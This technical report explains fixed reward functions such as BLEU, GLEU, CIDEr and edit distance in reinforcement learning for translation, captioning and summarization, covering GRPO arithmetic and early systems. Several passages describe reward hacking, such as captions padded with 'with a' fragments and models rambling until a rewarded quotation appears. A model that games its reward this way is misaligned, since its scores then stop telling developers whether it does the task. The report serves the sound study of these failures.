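# Hard-coded reward functions for generative models: BLEU, edit distance, and reference-free measures of text and image quality

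## What a hard-coded reward is and how a model is trained on one

A generative model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model first learns from a large collection of existing text or pictures, and later training adjusts it to do some task better, such as translating a sentence or drawing what a caption describes. Reinforcement learning measures performance by a reward, which is a number that a scoring procedure gives each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

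A hard-coded reward function, or fixed reward, is a scoring rule written before training begins and not fitted to human preferences. Chat assistants have usually been trained with a reward model instead, a second neural network that learns from human judgments to score outputs. One fixed reward is BLEU, the best-known score for machine translation, which rewards a translation for the runs of words it shares with a human translator's version. Another is edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Both need a reference, an output that someone has accepted as good for that prompt. Other fixed rewards need no reference, such as a measure of how closely the fine texture of a picture resembles that of ordinary photographs.

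### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop for language models. The policy receives a prompt and writes a complete output, the reward model returns one number for the whole output, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The loop then repeats with new prompts.

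Most of the work goes into building the reward model. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns to give the preferred one the higher score, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, needed comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. A hard-coded reward removes the need for the comparisons and the extra network, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. Lambert describes the same substitution in mathematics and programming, where a checking function returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. BLEU and edit distance can also replace the reward model, but they return a graded value, and a high value does not guarantee that the output is right.

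Replacing a hard-coded reward with a learned one requires few other changes to training. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the same training algorithm with both kinds of reward to train language models to translate between English and Chinese. In one set of runs, the reward for a well-formed answer came from BLEU. In another, it came from COMETKiwi, a network trained on human ratings of translations, which takes the source sentence and the translation as input and needs no reference.

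### Why reinforcement learning

Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient. For each weight, training software calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. BLEU provides no useful gradient because it counts matches in the finished string, after a sampler has picked words using the model's probabilities. A tiny change in one weight shifts those probabilities slightly, but the chosen words and the score almost always stay the same. When a word does change, the score jumps. Edit distance has the same problem. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives this lack of a useful gradient as the reason for using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with BLEU and with ROUGE, a related score for summaries.

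The way round the obstacle is to stop asking for the slope of one output's score and to ask for the slope of the average score over everything the model might write. That average is a sum, over all possible outputs y to a prompt x, of the probability π(y | x) times the reward r(x, y). The weights affect only the probabilities, which are smooth. Since the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the slope of the average, J, comes out as

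∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E stands for the average over outputs drawn from the model itself. In words: sample an output, find the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that output more probable, and take a step in that direction in proportion to its reward. For text, log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) has the formula in that form. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it can come from any procedure that ends in a number. In *Decomposer* (2026), whose subject is turning music notation back into programs, it comes from running the program that the model wrote.

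The formula gives noisy updates. BLEU is never negative, so each update pushes up the probability of every sampled output with any overlap, though less for poor outputs. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, reduces the noise considerably without changing the expected direction of the update, as Lambert shows. Outputs with rewards above the baseline then become more probable, and those with rewards below it become less probable.

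### Group relative policy optimization

The algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard choice, trains another network, about the same size as the policy, to predict it. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced that network with a simple average and called the resulting algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO works as follows.

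1. Take a prompt and sample a group of outputs from the current policy. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question, Feng and colleagues 8.
2. Score each output.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of outputs with a negative one. A clipping rule ends the push once a probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction since sampling; Feng and colleagues set the limit at 20%.
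5. Go on to new prompts, sampling from the updated policy.

Suppose a model translates one sentence four times and the translations score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.35. The squared deviations average 0.0225, so the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
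| D | 0.6 | +0.25 | +1.67 |

(The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Software that divides by one less than the group size gets 0.17, and slightly smaller advantages.)

The effect of a score depends on the rest of its group. Here, a score of 0.3 slightly lowers the output's probability, but in a group averaging 0.1 it would raise it. The overall size of the differences between scores doesn't matter, because they are divided by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.34, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.38 produce exactly the advantages in the table, although the gaps are a tenth as wide and might come from one phrase that happened to match the reference. Lambert discusses this side effect and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

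If all four translations score 0.3, every deviation is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the reward on that prompt, whether the translations were all good or all bad. A fixed reward that rarely gives different scores to outputs for the same prompt therefore wastes most of the computation spent on sampling.

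One output in the wrong layout can have nearly the same effect. Feng and colleagues added 1 to the score of every answer in the required layout and gave any other answer a flat −3. If every output follows the layout, subtracting the mean cancels the added 1. But if output D breaks the layout, the rewards are 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and −3, and the advantages become about +0.54, +0.60, +0.60 and −1.73. The difference in quality between A and B is now almost negligible compared with the penalty for D. The model therefore learns the layout first and translation afterwards, as Feng and colleagues intended.

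Every token in an output receives the same advantage, including in recent work such as *ReMaRL* (2026). A clumsy word in output D gets the same positive advantage as the well-chosen words around it. It takes many samples for training to favor the words that tend to occur in better translations.

### The same reference in supervised fine-tuning

A developer who has references can also train on them directly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the reference, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Shao and colleagues write SFT and GRPO as one formula, in which each update is the gradient of an output's log-probability times a coefficient. SFT takes its outputs from a dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, while GRPO takes them from the model and uses a coefficient that depends on the advantage.

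Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" and the model tends to write "The committee put off the vote until Monday". SFT makes "postponed" more likely after "The committee", but it doesn't train the model on how to continue after "put off", because those words never occur in the training text. Reinforcement learning with BLEU scores the model's own sentence and rewards the long stretch it shares with the reference. Neither method accounts for "put off" meaning "postponed", and under both the ideal output for this prompt is a word-for-word copy of the reference. The methods differ when several translations are equally acceptable. With enough examples, SFT moves the model toward the proportions in which translators chose each wording, whereas maximizing an expected score favours the single wording that scores best on average.

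SFT has the clear advantage that it can teach a model an output it would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding any output that contained it. Qwen2-7B rose from producing the quotation in 3.5% of samples to 99.9%. Qwen3-8B did not produce it once in 10,000 samples before training, and remained at zero afterward. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only 10%. At that starting rate, with eight samples per prompt, fewer than one group in twenty-five would contain a success. In the other groups, every sample would get the same all-or-nothing reward, leaving no difference to learn from.

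A graded score eases the problem because a close answer earns more than a distant one. When Clay and colleagues used edit distance to reward closeness to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B ended near 50%. But a model that had already been trained on the quotation in SFT finished with fewer exact matches under edit distance than under the all-or-nothing reward. They suggest this was probably because a close copy earned almost as much as a perfect one.

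### Reward hacking, overoptimization and the KL penalty

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score was meant to measure. The film-quotation reward was obviously vulnerable to this. Because the quotation counted wherever it appeared, a model could ramble until it came up. Clay and colleagues prevented this by penalizing length. Overoptimization is the same problem seen over the course of training. At first the outputs improve as the score rises, but past some point the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized model may score just as well on new prompts, because the fault is in the measure.

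Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable with learned reward models, but regards mathematics and code as fairly safe from it because they can be checked exactly. BLEU falls between these cases because it is as exact as a unit test but only a proxy for quality. For example, a translation can match its reference in every word except a missing "not", which reverses the meaning.

The usual way to keep the policy close to the starting model is a KL penalty. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. With β at 0.1, if one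 output scores 0.3 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 20. Gibberish that was a billion times less likely than a sensible sentence under the starting model therefore stays rare even if it scores somewhat better.

The weight given to the penalty varies. Shao and colleagues used 0.04. Feng and colleagues set it to zero because the penalty kept their models from trying out answers of different lengths. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning also leave the penalty out. The penalty limits how far a model can exploit a bad score, but it doesn't fix the score.

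### From formula to reward model

Rewards can be hard-coded to different degrees. BLEU and edit distance are pure formulas with no trained component. The size of an image file after compression also needs no trained component, and a developer can use it to favour simple or intricate pictures. NIQE, a score for single images, is a formula too, but some of its numbers come from data. It measures how far a picture's local statistics are from those of a collection of undistorted photographs, and the photographs need no human ratings. FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, is less hard-coded than NIQE because it measures distance inside a trained network. The network is frozen, meaning it stays unchanged while the generator learns.

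A fixed reward differs from a reward model in what its network learned from, not in whether the network is frozen, since COMETKiwi also stays unchanged while the translator learns. FID's network learned from labels that name the object in a photograph, whereas COMETKiwi learned from people's ratings of translation quality, which effectively makes it a reward model. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the reward model in *DeepSeekMath*, which learned from answers that a rule had marked correct or incorrect, with no human preferences involved. It can still misjudge answers unlike those it trained on, so for practical purposes it belongs with the reward models.

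A score's place on this scale affects how people find its faults. The definition of edit distance makes it clear that the score ignores meaning, but a network's weaknesses usually appear only when a generator starts to exploit them. This report uses "hard-coded" to include pure formulas, scores such as NIQE that use statistics fitted to natural images, and distances inside a frozen network, such as FID. It discusses predictors trained on human ratings for comparison.

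## How BLEU scores a text and what signal it gives in training

BLEU, short for bilingual evaluation understudy, is at the pure-formula end of that scale. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 as a stand-in for human judges, who were too slow and expensive to consult after every small change to a translation system. BLEU counts runs of words called n-grams, where n is the number of words in the run.

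### The formula

With one reference, the score of an output is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The term p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. BP, the brevity penalty, depends only on the lengths of the output and the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, though researchers often multiply it by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

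Each part of BLEU keeps a certain kind of bad output from scoring well. A system could get a perfect p₁ by repeating one common word, so BLEU clips the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference is "the patient should not take this drug with alcohol", an output consisting of "the" seven times has a p₁ of 1/7 with clipping and would have 7/7 without it. Counting longer runs of words tests word order, because the reference's own words in random order would still have a perfect p₁ but would match few runs of three or four. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product, which is low if any one of them is low. With an ordinary average, a high p₁ could make up for the lack of any longer match.

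Precision alone would favor very short outputs. "Take this drug with alcohol" consists entirely of runs from the reference, so all four of its precisions equal 1. To correct for this, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output's word count c is greater than the reference's word count r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Here it lowers the score to e^(1 − 9/5), or 0.45, which is still moderate even though the output gives the opposite of the right instruction. Long outputs need no separate penalty because every surplus word increases the denominators of the precisions.

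When there are several references, BLEU credits each n-gram up to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. It sets r to the length of the reference closest in length to the output.

### Two translations of a warning

Suppose a model translates the warning twice. Output A, "the patient should take this drug with alcohol", drops the "not". Output B, "do not combine this medicine with alcohol", is correct.

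| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 8/8 | 4/7 |
| p₂ | 6/7 | 1/6 |
| p₃ | 4/6 | 0/5 |
| p₄ | 2/5 | 0/4 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |

For A, the product of the precisions is 0.229, its fourth root is 0.69, and the brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.61. Output B shares no three-word run with the reference, so its three-word precision is zero, which makes the product zero.

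How much a missing word lowers the score depends on the word's position, not on its meaning. If A had dropped "this" instead of "not", its precisions and its score of 0.61 would be the same. If it had dropped only the opening "the", every remaining run of words would be intact and the score would be 0.88.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that many different texts must score at least as well as a given output. One can cut a sentence between any two neighboring words that do not form a matching pair, then rearrange the pieces without losing a match. An output of k words with b matching pairs therefore has at least (k − b)! orderings that score no worse. Output B has at least 6!, or 720, an 18-word sentence in their paper has at least 40,320, and some translations from a 2005 evaluation have more than 10⁷³. A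 fluent language model seldom writes scrambled sentences, so it is more worrying in training that any other word can replace a word that matches nothing without lowering the score. "Do not avoid this medicine with alcohol" gets the same score as B under every version of BLEU.

More references help. Adding "do not take this medicine with alcohol" as a second reference raises B's score from 0 to 0.49, though A still scores higher. But as Callison-Burch and colleagues point out, extra references also give an output more phrases to match, and the matched phrases may not belong together.

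### From a test set to a single output

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for a whole test set. It adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, so the result is not an average of sentence scores. If A and B made up a two-sentence test set, the pooled precisions would be 12/15, 7/13, 4/11 and 2/9, and BLEU would be 0.35. B's missing three-word matches would lower the score but not make it zero. Over 2,000 sentences, the total number of matches is hardly ever zero. Reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each output, and zeros are common in single outputs, especially with one reference and short texts, since an output of three words or fewer has no four-word runs.

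The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. SacreBLEU, the standard software for computing BLEU, by default replaces the first zero count with 1/2 and the next with 1/4. Another method adds one to every match count and every total. In 2016, Google researchers instead devised a new score, GLEU, for reinforcement learning on single sentences. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, computes the share that match in the output and the share that match in the reference, and takes the smaller. It needs no brevity penalty because a short output matches little of the reference, and it is zero only when no words match.

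The table adds two more outputs. C, "this medicine must not be mixed with alcohol", is correct, and D, "the patient can take alcohol", is wrong.

| Output | Meaning | Unsmoothed BLEU | SacreBLEU smoothing | Add-one smoothing | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reversed | 0.61 | 0.610 | 0.660 | 0.67 |
| B | correct | 0 | 0.117 | 0.209 | 0.17 |
| C | correct | 0 | 0.116 | 0.212 | 0.17 |
| D | wrong | 0 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.17 |

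All four methods score A far above the others. They differ on the rest, and GLEU gives B, C and D the same score because each shares 5 of the reference's 30 runs.

Scores also depend on tokenization, the rule for cutting text into words. Suppose A ends with a period and the reference doesn't. If the software splits only at spaces, "alcohol." and "alcohol" are different words, and A's score falls from 0.61 to 0.44. If it treats the period as a separate token, the score is 0.60. Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so splitting at spaces can turn a whole clause into one token that will almost never match. One variant, spBLEU, avoids this by counting runs of subword units from a shared segmentation model. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as a reward for chat models and suspect that the common 13a tokenizer handles equations and languages written without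 spaces poorly.

Over a test set, BLEU's brevity penalty depends only on total lengths, so longer translations can offset shorter ones. When outputs are scored one at a time, the penalty applies in full to every translation that is more concise than its reference. B, for example, loses a quarter of its smoothed score for using seven words where the translator used nine. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU agreed less with chatbot users' preferences the more the reference and the outputs differed in length.

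### The signal inside a GRPO group

Suppose a GRPO group consists of A, B, C and D. Under unsmoothed BLEU, A gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a score of 0.06 for A would have given the same advantages. The update pushes the model toward A, which omits the "not", and equally away from the other three, although two of them are correct translations and one is wrong. Smoothing barely changes this, because A still scores far higher than the others.

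Smoothing matters more when no output in the group has a long match. If A is removed, unsmoothed BLEU and GLEU give B, C and D identical scores, so the group provides no signal. SacreBLEU's smoothing gives three scores within 0.004 of one another, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized training signals of +1.19 for B, +0.07 for C and −1.26 for D. Add-one smoothing produces +0.59, +0.82 and −1.41, so training favors C most instead of B. The order of the signals therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant chosen to avoid zeros. D correctly comes last under both smoothing rules, but only because it is short, and it would come first without the brevity penalty.

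Longer outputs and additional references create more chances of a four-word match, so fewer groups have scores that are all equal or differ only through smoothing. They don't change what counts as a match. A developer who uses BLEU as a reward can at least check how often such groups occur before training.

### ROUGE, chrF and CIDEr

Three related scores are also common in work on generated text. ROUGE, designed for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers. It counts shared n-grams or, in the ROUGE-L version, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. chrF combines precision with recall and compares runs of up to six characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for "mixing" where the reference has "mixed". CIDEr, designed for image captions, compares a caption's n-grams with those of several human captions and gives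 more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole collection, so "fire hydrant" counts for more than "in the".

### Agreement with human judges

In the first, small comparison supporting BLEU, Papineni and colleagues reported that it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did and separated human from machine translations. The same year, Doddington (2002) studied BLEU using evaluations that DARPA, the US defense research agency, held in 1994 and 2001. BLEU correlated very strongly with human assessments across machine systems but much less across professional translators. The professionals still scored distinctly better than the machines.

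Callison-Burch and colleagues examined a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in which the entry that judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. It was the only one of seven entries that was not fully automatic. People working only in English had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variation with this entry included, and 87% without it, in judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved. The other six systems all used the same statistical approach, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

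In a second test, the same researchers trained a statistical system on 1/64 of its usual data, so that its BLEU score was just above that of Systran, a rule-based program. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and the ratings showed that BLEU had badly understated Systran's quality. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing similar systems, tracking gradual changes to one system, and tuning a system's parameters until a better metric is available, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. Reinforcement learning is initially a suitable use, because it compares outputs of a single model.

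Even among ordinary systems, a high correlation with human ratings can be misleading. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalyzed the 2019 results of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. A few systems were much worse than the rest, and almost any metric would score them low, which can inflate its correlation. For English to German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 over 22 systems and 0.81 without two such outliers. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation, as it did for Gujarati to English, from 0.83 to 0.97.

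Mathur and colleagues then compared systems in pairs, as researchers do to check whether a change helped. Published papers commonly reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, but human raters saw a real improvement only about half the time when the difference was that size. At a difference of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, raters still preferred one system in half the cases.

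By 2022 BLEU was competing with learned metrics, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics with the judgments of professional translators and trained raters, who marked every error in the outputs and weighted it by severity. The comparison covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference. It put 71% of system pairs in the same order as the experts, against 73% for chrF and 87% for the best learned metric. In English to German, where many systems were close in quality, BLEU's correlation with the expert scores across systems was only 0.18.

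The choice of human judges affects such results. For translation into English, the competition also collected ratings from crowd workers who saw a reference but not the source. N-gram scores matched those ratings best. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to workers quickly comparing the wording with the reference, roughly as BLEU does, instead of reading for meaning. Mathur and colleagues relied partly on an earlier round of such ratings, so their figures may overstate how well BLEU performs.

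Agreement on single sentences matters more for training. Freitag and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. BLEU's tau was between 0.14 and 0.17, while the best learned metrics reached about 0.37 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.15 means that BLEU orders 57.5% of pairs as the experts do, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is a rough guide to signal quality in training, because the pairs include translations of different sentences, whereas a GRPO group contains only translations of the same one.

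In the newest WMT results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025), large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on individual segments. Reference-based metrics include learned metrics as well as BLEU, so this result supports using references more than it supports counting n-grams.

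Some recent translation research reports BLEU but trains on other scores. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a translator to decide when to look things up, using a reward that combined the learned metric COMET with a language model's assessment. On Chinese idioms, their system scored slightly lower than a competing method on BLEU (24.62 to 24.95) but clearly higher on a separate measure of how well the idioms came across (0.728 to 0.643). Their system had an advantage on the idiom measure because it had trained on a language model's assessments.

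### Why systems are easier to rank than sentences

Most of the error in a sentence's BLEU score comes from chance, such as whether the reference translator wrote "drug" or "medicine", and this error averages out over a test set. Suppose one system is truly better by 2 BLEU points, and chance adds or subtracts about 20 points to the difference on any one sentence. The better system then has a 54% chance of scoring higher on a single sentence. Over 1,000 sentences, the chance error in the average difference shrinks to 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points, and the better system scores higher more than 99.9% of the time.

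A competition includes good and bad systems, and this wide range of quality also makes any reasonable score look accurate. The outputs in a GRPO group come from one model on one prompt, so they are usually much closer in quality.

Training also has an averaging effect, because the model's weights accumulate updates from thousands of groups. Low agreement on single sentences therefore slows learning without necessarily sending it in the wrong direction. But averaging doesn't remove errors that always point the same way. BLEU underrated Systran across a whole set of sentences because Systran's phrasing differed systematically from the references. Training on BLEU likewise pushes a policy steadily toward the phrasing of whoever wrote the references, and adding prompts only makes that push more reliable.

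An experiment in the 2022 competition removed the dependence on one translator's wording by choosing translations without a human reference. Freitag and colleagues sampled 256 translations of each sentence from one model and used a metric to pick the one that agreed best with the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The experts' error scores, where lower is better, were as follows:

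| Metric that picked the translation | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| COMET | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| BLEURT | 1.11 | – | 2.51 |

COMET and BLEURT, both learned metrics, ranked far above BLEU for evaluating translations in the same competition. Yet the translations selected using BLEU had the fewest errors in two of the three language pairs. With 255 other samples for comparison, the wording of a good translation will probably appear somewhere among them.

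## Early systems trained on BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

Picking the best of 256 finished translations leaves the model unchanged. In 2015, researchers began training neural text generators on BLEU and similar scores. At the time, developers trained translation and captioning networks from scratch to predict each word of a reference from the words before it, as in SFT. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two problems with this method.

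Supervised training creates two problems for text generators. The first is exposure bias. In training the network always continues a correct reference, but in use it continues its own output. A single wrong word puts it in a situation that didn't occur in training, which makes further errors more likely. The second is that training penalized errors word by word, while researchers judged whole outputs by BLEU or ROUGE. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems because the network trains on text it generates itself, with the test score as the reward.

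### MIXER

An untrained network can't learn this way. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines, and a random one almost never shares a two-word run with the reference. Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start, so their method, MIXER, begins with 20 to 25 passes of supervised training through the data. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output and keeps supervised training for the rest. Every five passes, the REINFORCE part grows by another two or three words, until it covers the whole output.

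"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" compared MIXER with plain supervised training and with Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which sometimes feeds the network the previous word it generated but still trains it to predict the reference's next word. DAD addresses exposure bias without using a metric.

| Task and score | Supervised | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
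| German to English (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, DAD achieved about four-fifths of MIXER's gain, so most of the gain may have come from training the network on its own output words. In headline generation, DAD did worse than supervised training, and only the metric reward helped.

The gains also depended on the metric. The headline-generation model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues used no human raters, though they printed some sample headlines. One news item reported that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline stated as fact that Greece "does not take radical measures", and the supervised model's was ungrammatical.

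### Minimum risk training

A month later, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from older statistical translation systems. For each source sentence, they sampled up to 100 translations from the model, added the reference and removed duplicates. They then gave each translation y in this set a weight

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

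where P is the model's probability, the sum runs over the set, and α is 0.005. Training raises the weighted average of the translations' BLEU scores. Suppose there are three candidates with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give an average of 0.50, and shifting them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises it to 0.83.

The small exponent almost cancels the differences in probability. A translation a million times less likely than another still has 93% of the other's weight. The set includes the reference, so this weighting lets the model learn from a good translation that it would never have sampled.

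On five Chinese-to-English test sets, minimum risk training scored 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points higher than supervised training. The gains were smaller for English to French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese-to-English gained more because each sentence had four references and because Chinese is more distant from English. Training on BLEU also improved translation edit rate, a score based on edit distance, slightly more than training on edit rate itself did.

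Human judgments matched the BLEU result. Two evaluators compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and supervised training in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. The sample was small, but the BLEU gain was well above the 1 to 2 points that Mathur and colleagues later found unreliable.

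### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much larger test. Google first trained its English-to-French model on 36 million sentence pairs until supervised learning stopped improving it, which took about six days on 96 GPUs. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning for three days, using GLEU as the reward and the mean reward of 15 samples as the baseline. Google kept the supervised objective in the loss at a small weight to stabilize training.

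Average BLEU over eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 points on the data used for tuning. Google then combined the eight French models into one system and had bilingual raters score 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
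| Neural, supervised only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible explanations: too few sentences were rated, the BLEU gain was too small for raters to notice, or BLEU doesn't match quality as people perceive it. The ratings are not enough to distinguish between them. A difference of 0.02 is not evidence of harm, but it gave Google no reason to do the extra training, and the company left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

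Two rules applied while the model generates text achieved part of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. One corrects a bias toward short outputs, and the other penalizes untranslated source words. Together they raised the supervised model from 30.3 to 31.4 on the tuning data, but the reinforced model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning had apparently already taught the reinforced model to translate the whole sentence, which BLEU encourages through its brevity penalty.

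### Self-critical training of image captioners

Captioning seemed a better fit for a fixed score, because the standard dataset, MSCOCO, has five human captions for each picture. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced a new baseline for training on CIDEr. The model writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word, and the second caption's score is the baseline for the first.

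Rennie and colleagues also trained the same captioner on other metrics, including METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems.

| Trained on | BLEU | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only (supervised) | 28.6 | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 |

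Training on each metric produced the best result on that metric. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three scores, while training on METEOR raised its own score by 1.8 points but lowered the other three. A combination of four stronger models trained on CIDEr scored 114.7 on the official MSCOCO test, compared with a previous best of 104.9.

In early runs with CIDEr as the reward, much of the gain came from reward hacking through captions with fragments such as "with a" and "and a", even though this version of CIDEr already limited credit for repeated words and penalized wrong lengths. Rennie and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to the rule, counting the end of the sentence as a word. Human captions almost never end in "a", so a caption that broke off there no longer matched them at its end.

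Rennie and colleagues judged the captions themselves, without a rater study. They found that all the systems did about equally well on ordinary MSCOCO pictures, and that their best models described unusual scenes more accurately after CIDEr training. For a picture of a boat in an odd place, the supervised version of a strong model wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", and the CIDEr-trained version wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The typical probability that the model gave each word of its caption rose from 29% to 82%. A simpler model's probability also rose, from 37% to 69%, even though it called the boat "a statue of a man on a bike with a building".

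*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that the usual captioning metrics agree poorly with human judgment, and that human raters gave higher scores to captions from a model trained on a new metric, SPIDEr. SPIDEr combines CIDEr with a comparison of the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that self-critical training nevertheless became the standard way to train captioners. Luo sampled five captions per picture and used the average score of the other four as each caption's baseline. This raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 with one type of network, but by an average of only 0.6 points over five runs with another. GRPO's baseline is nearly the same but includes the output itself in the average.

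### Summaries trained on ROUGE

In summarization, readers' ratings differed sharply from ROUGE scores. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) started with a supervised summarizer of CNN and Daily Mail articles and continued training it with the self-critical method, using ROUGE-L as the reward. They trained one version on the reward alone and another on a mix of the reward and the supervised objective. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

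| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
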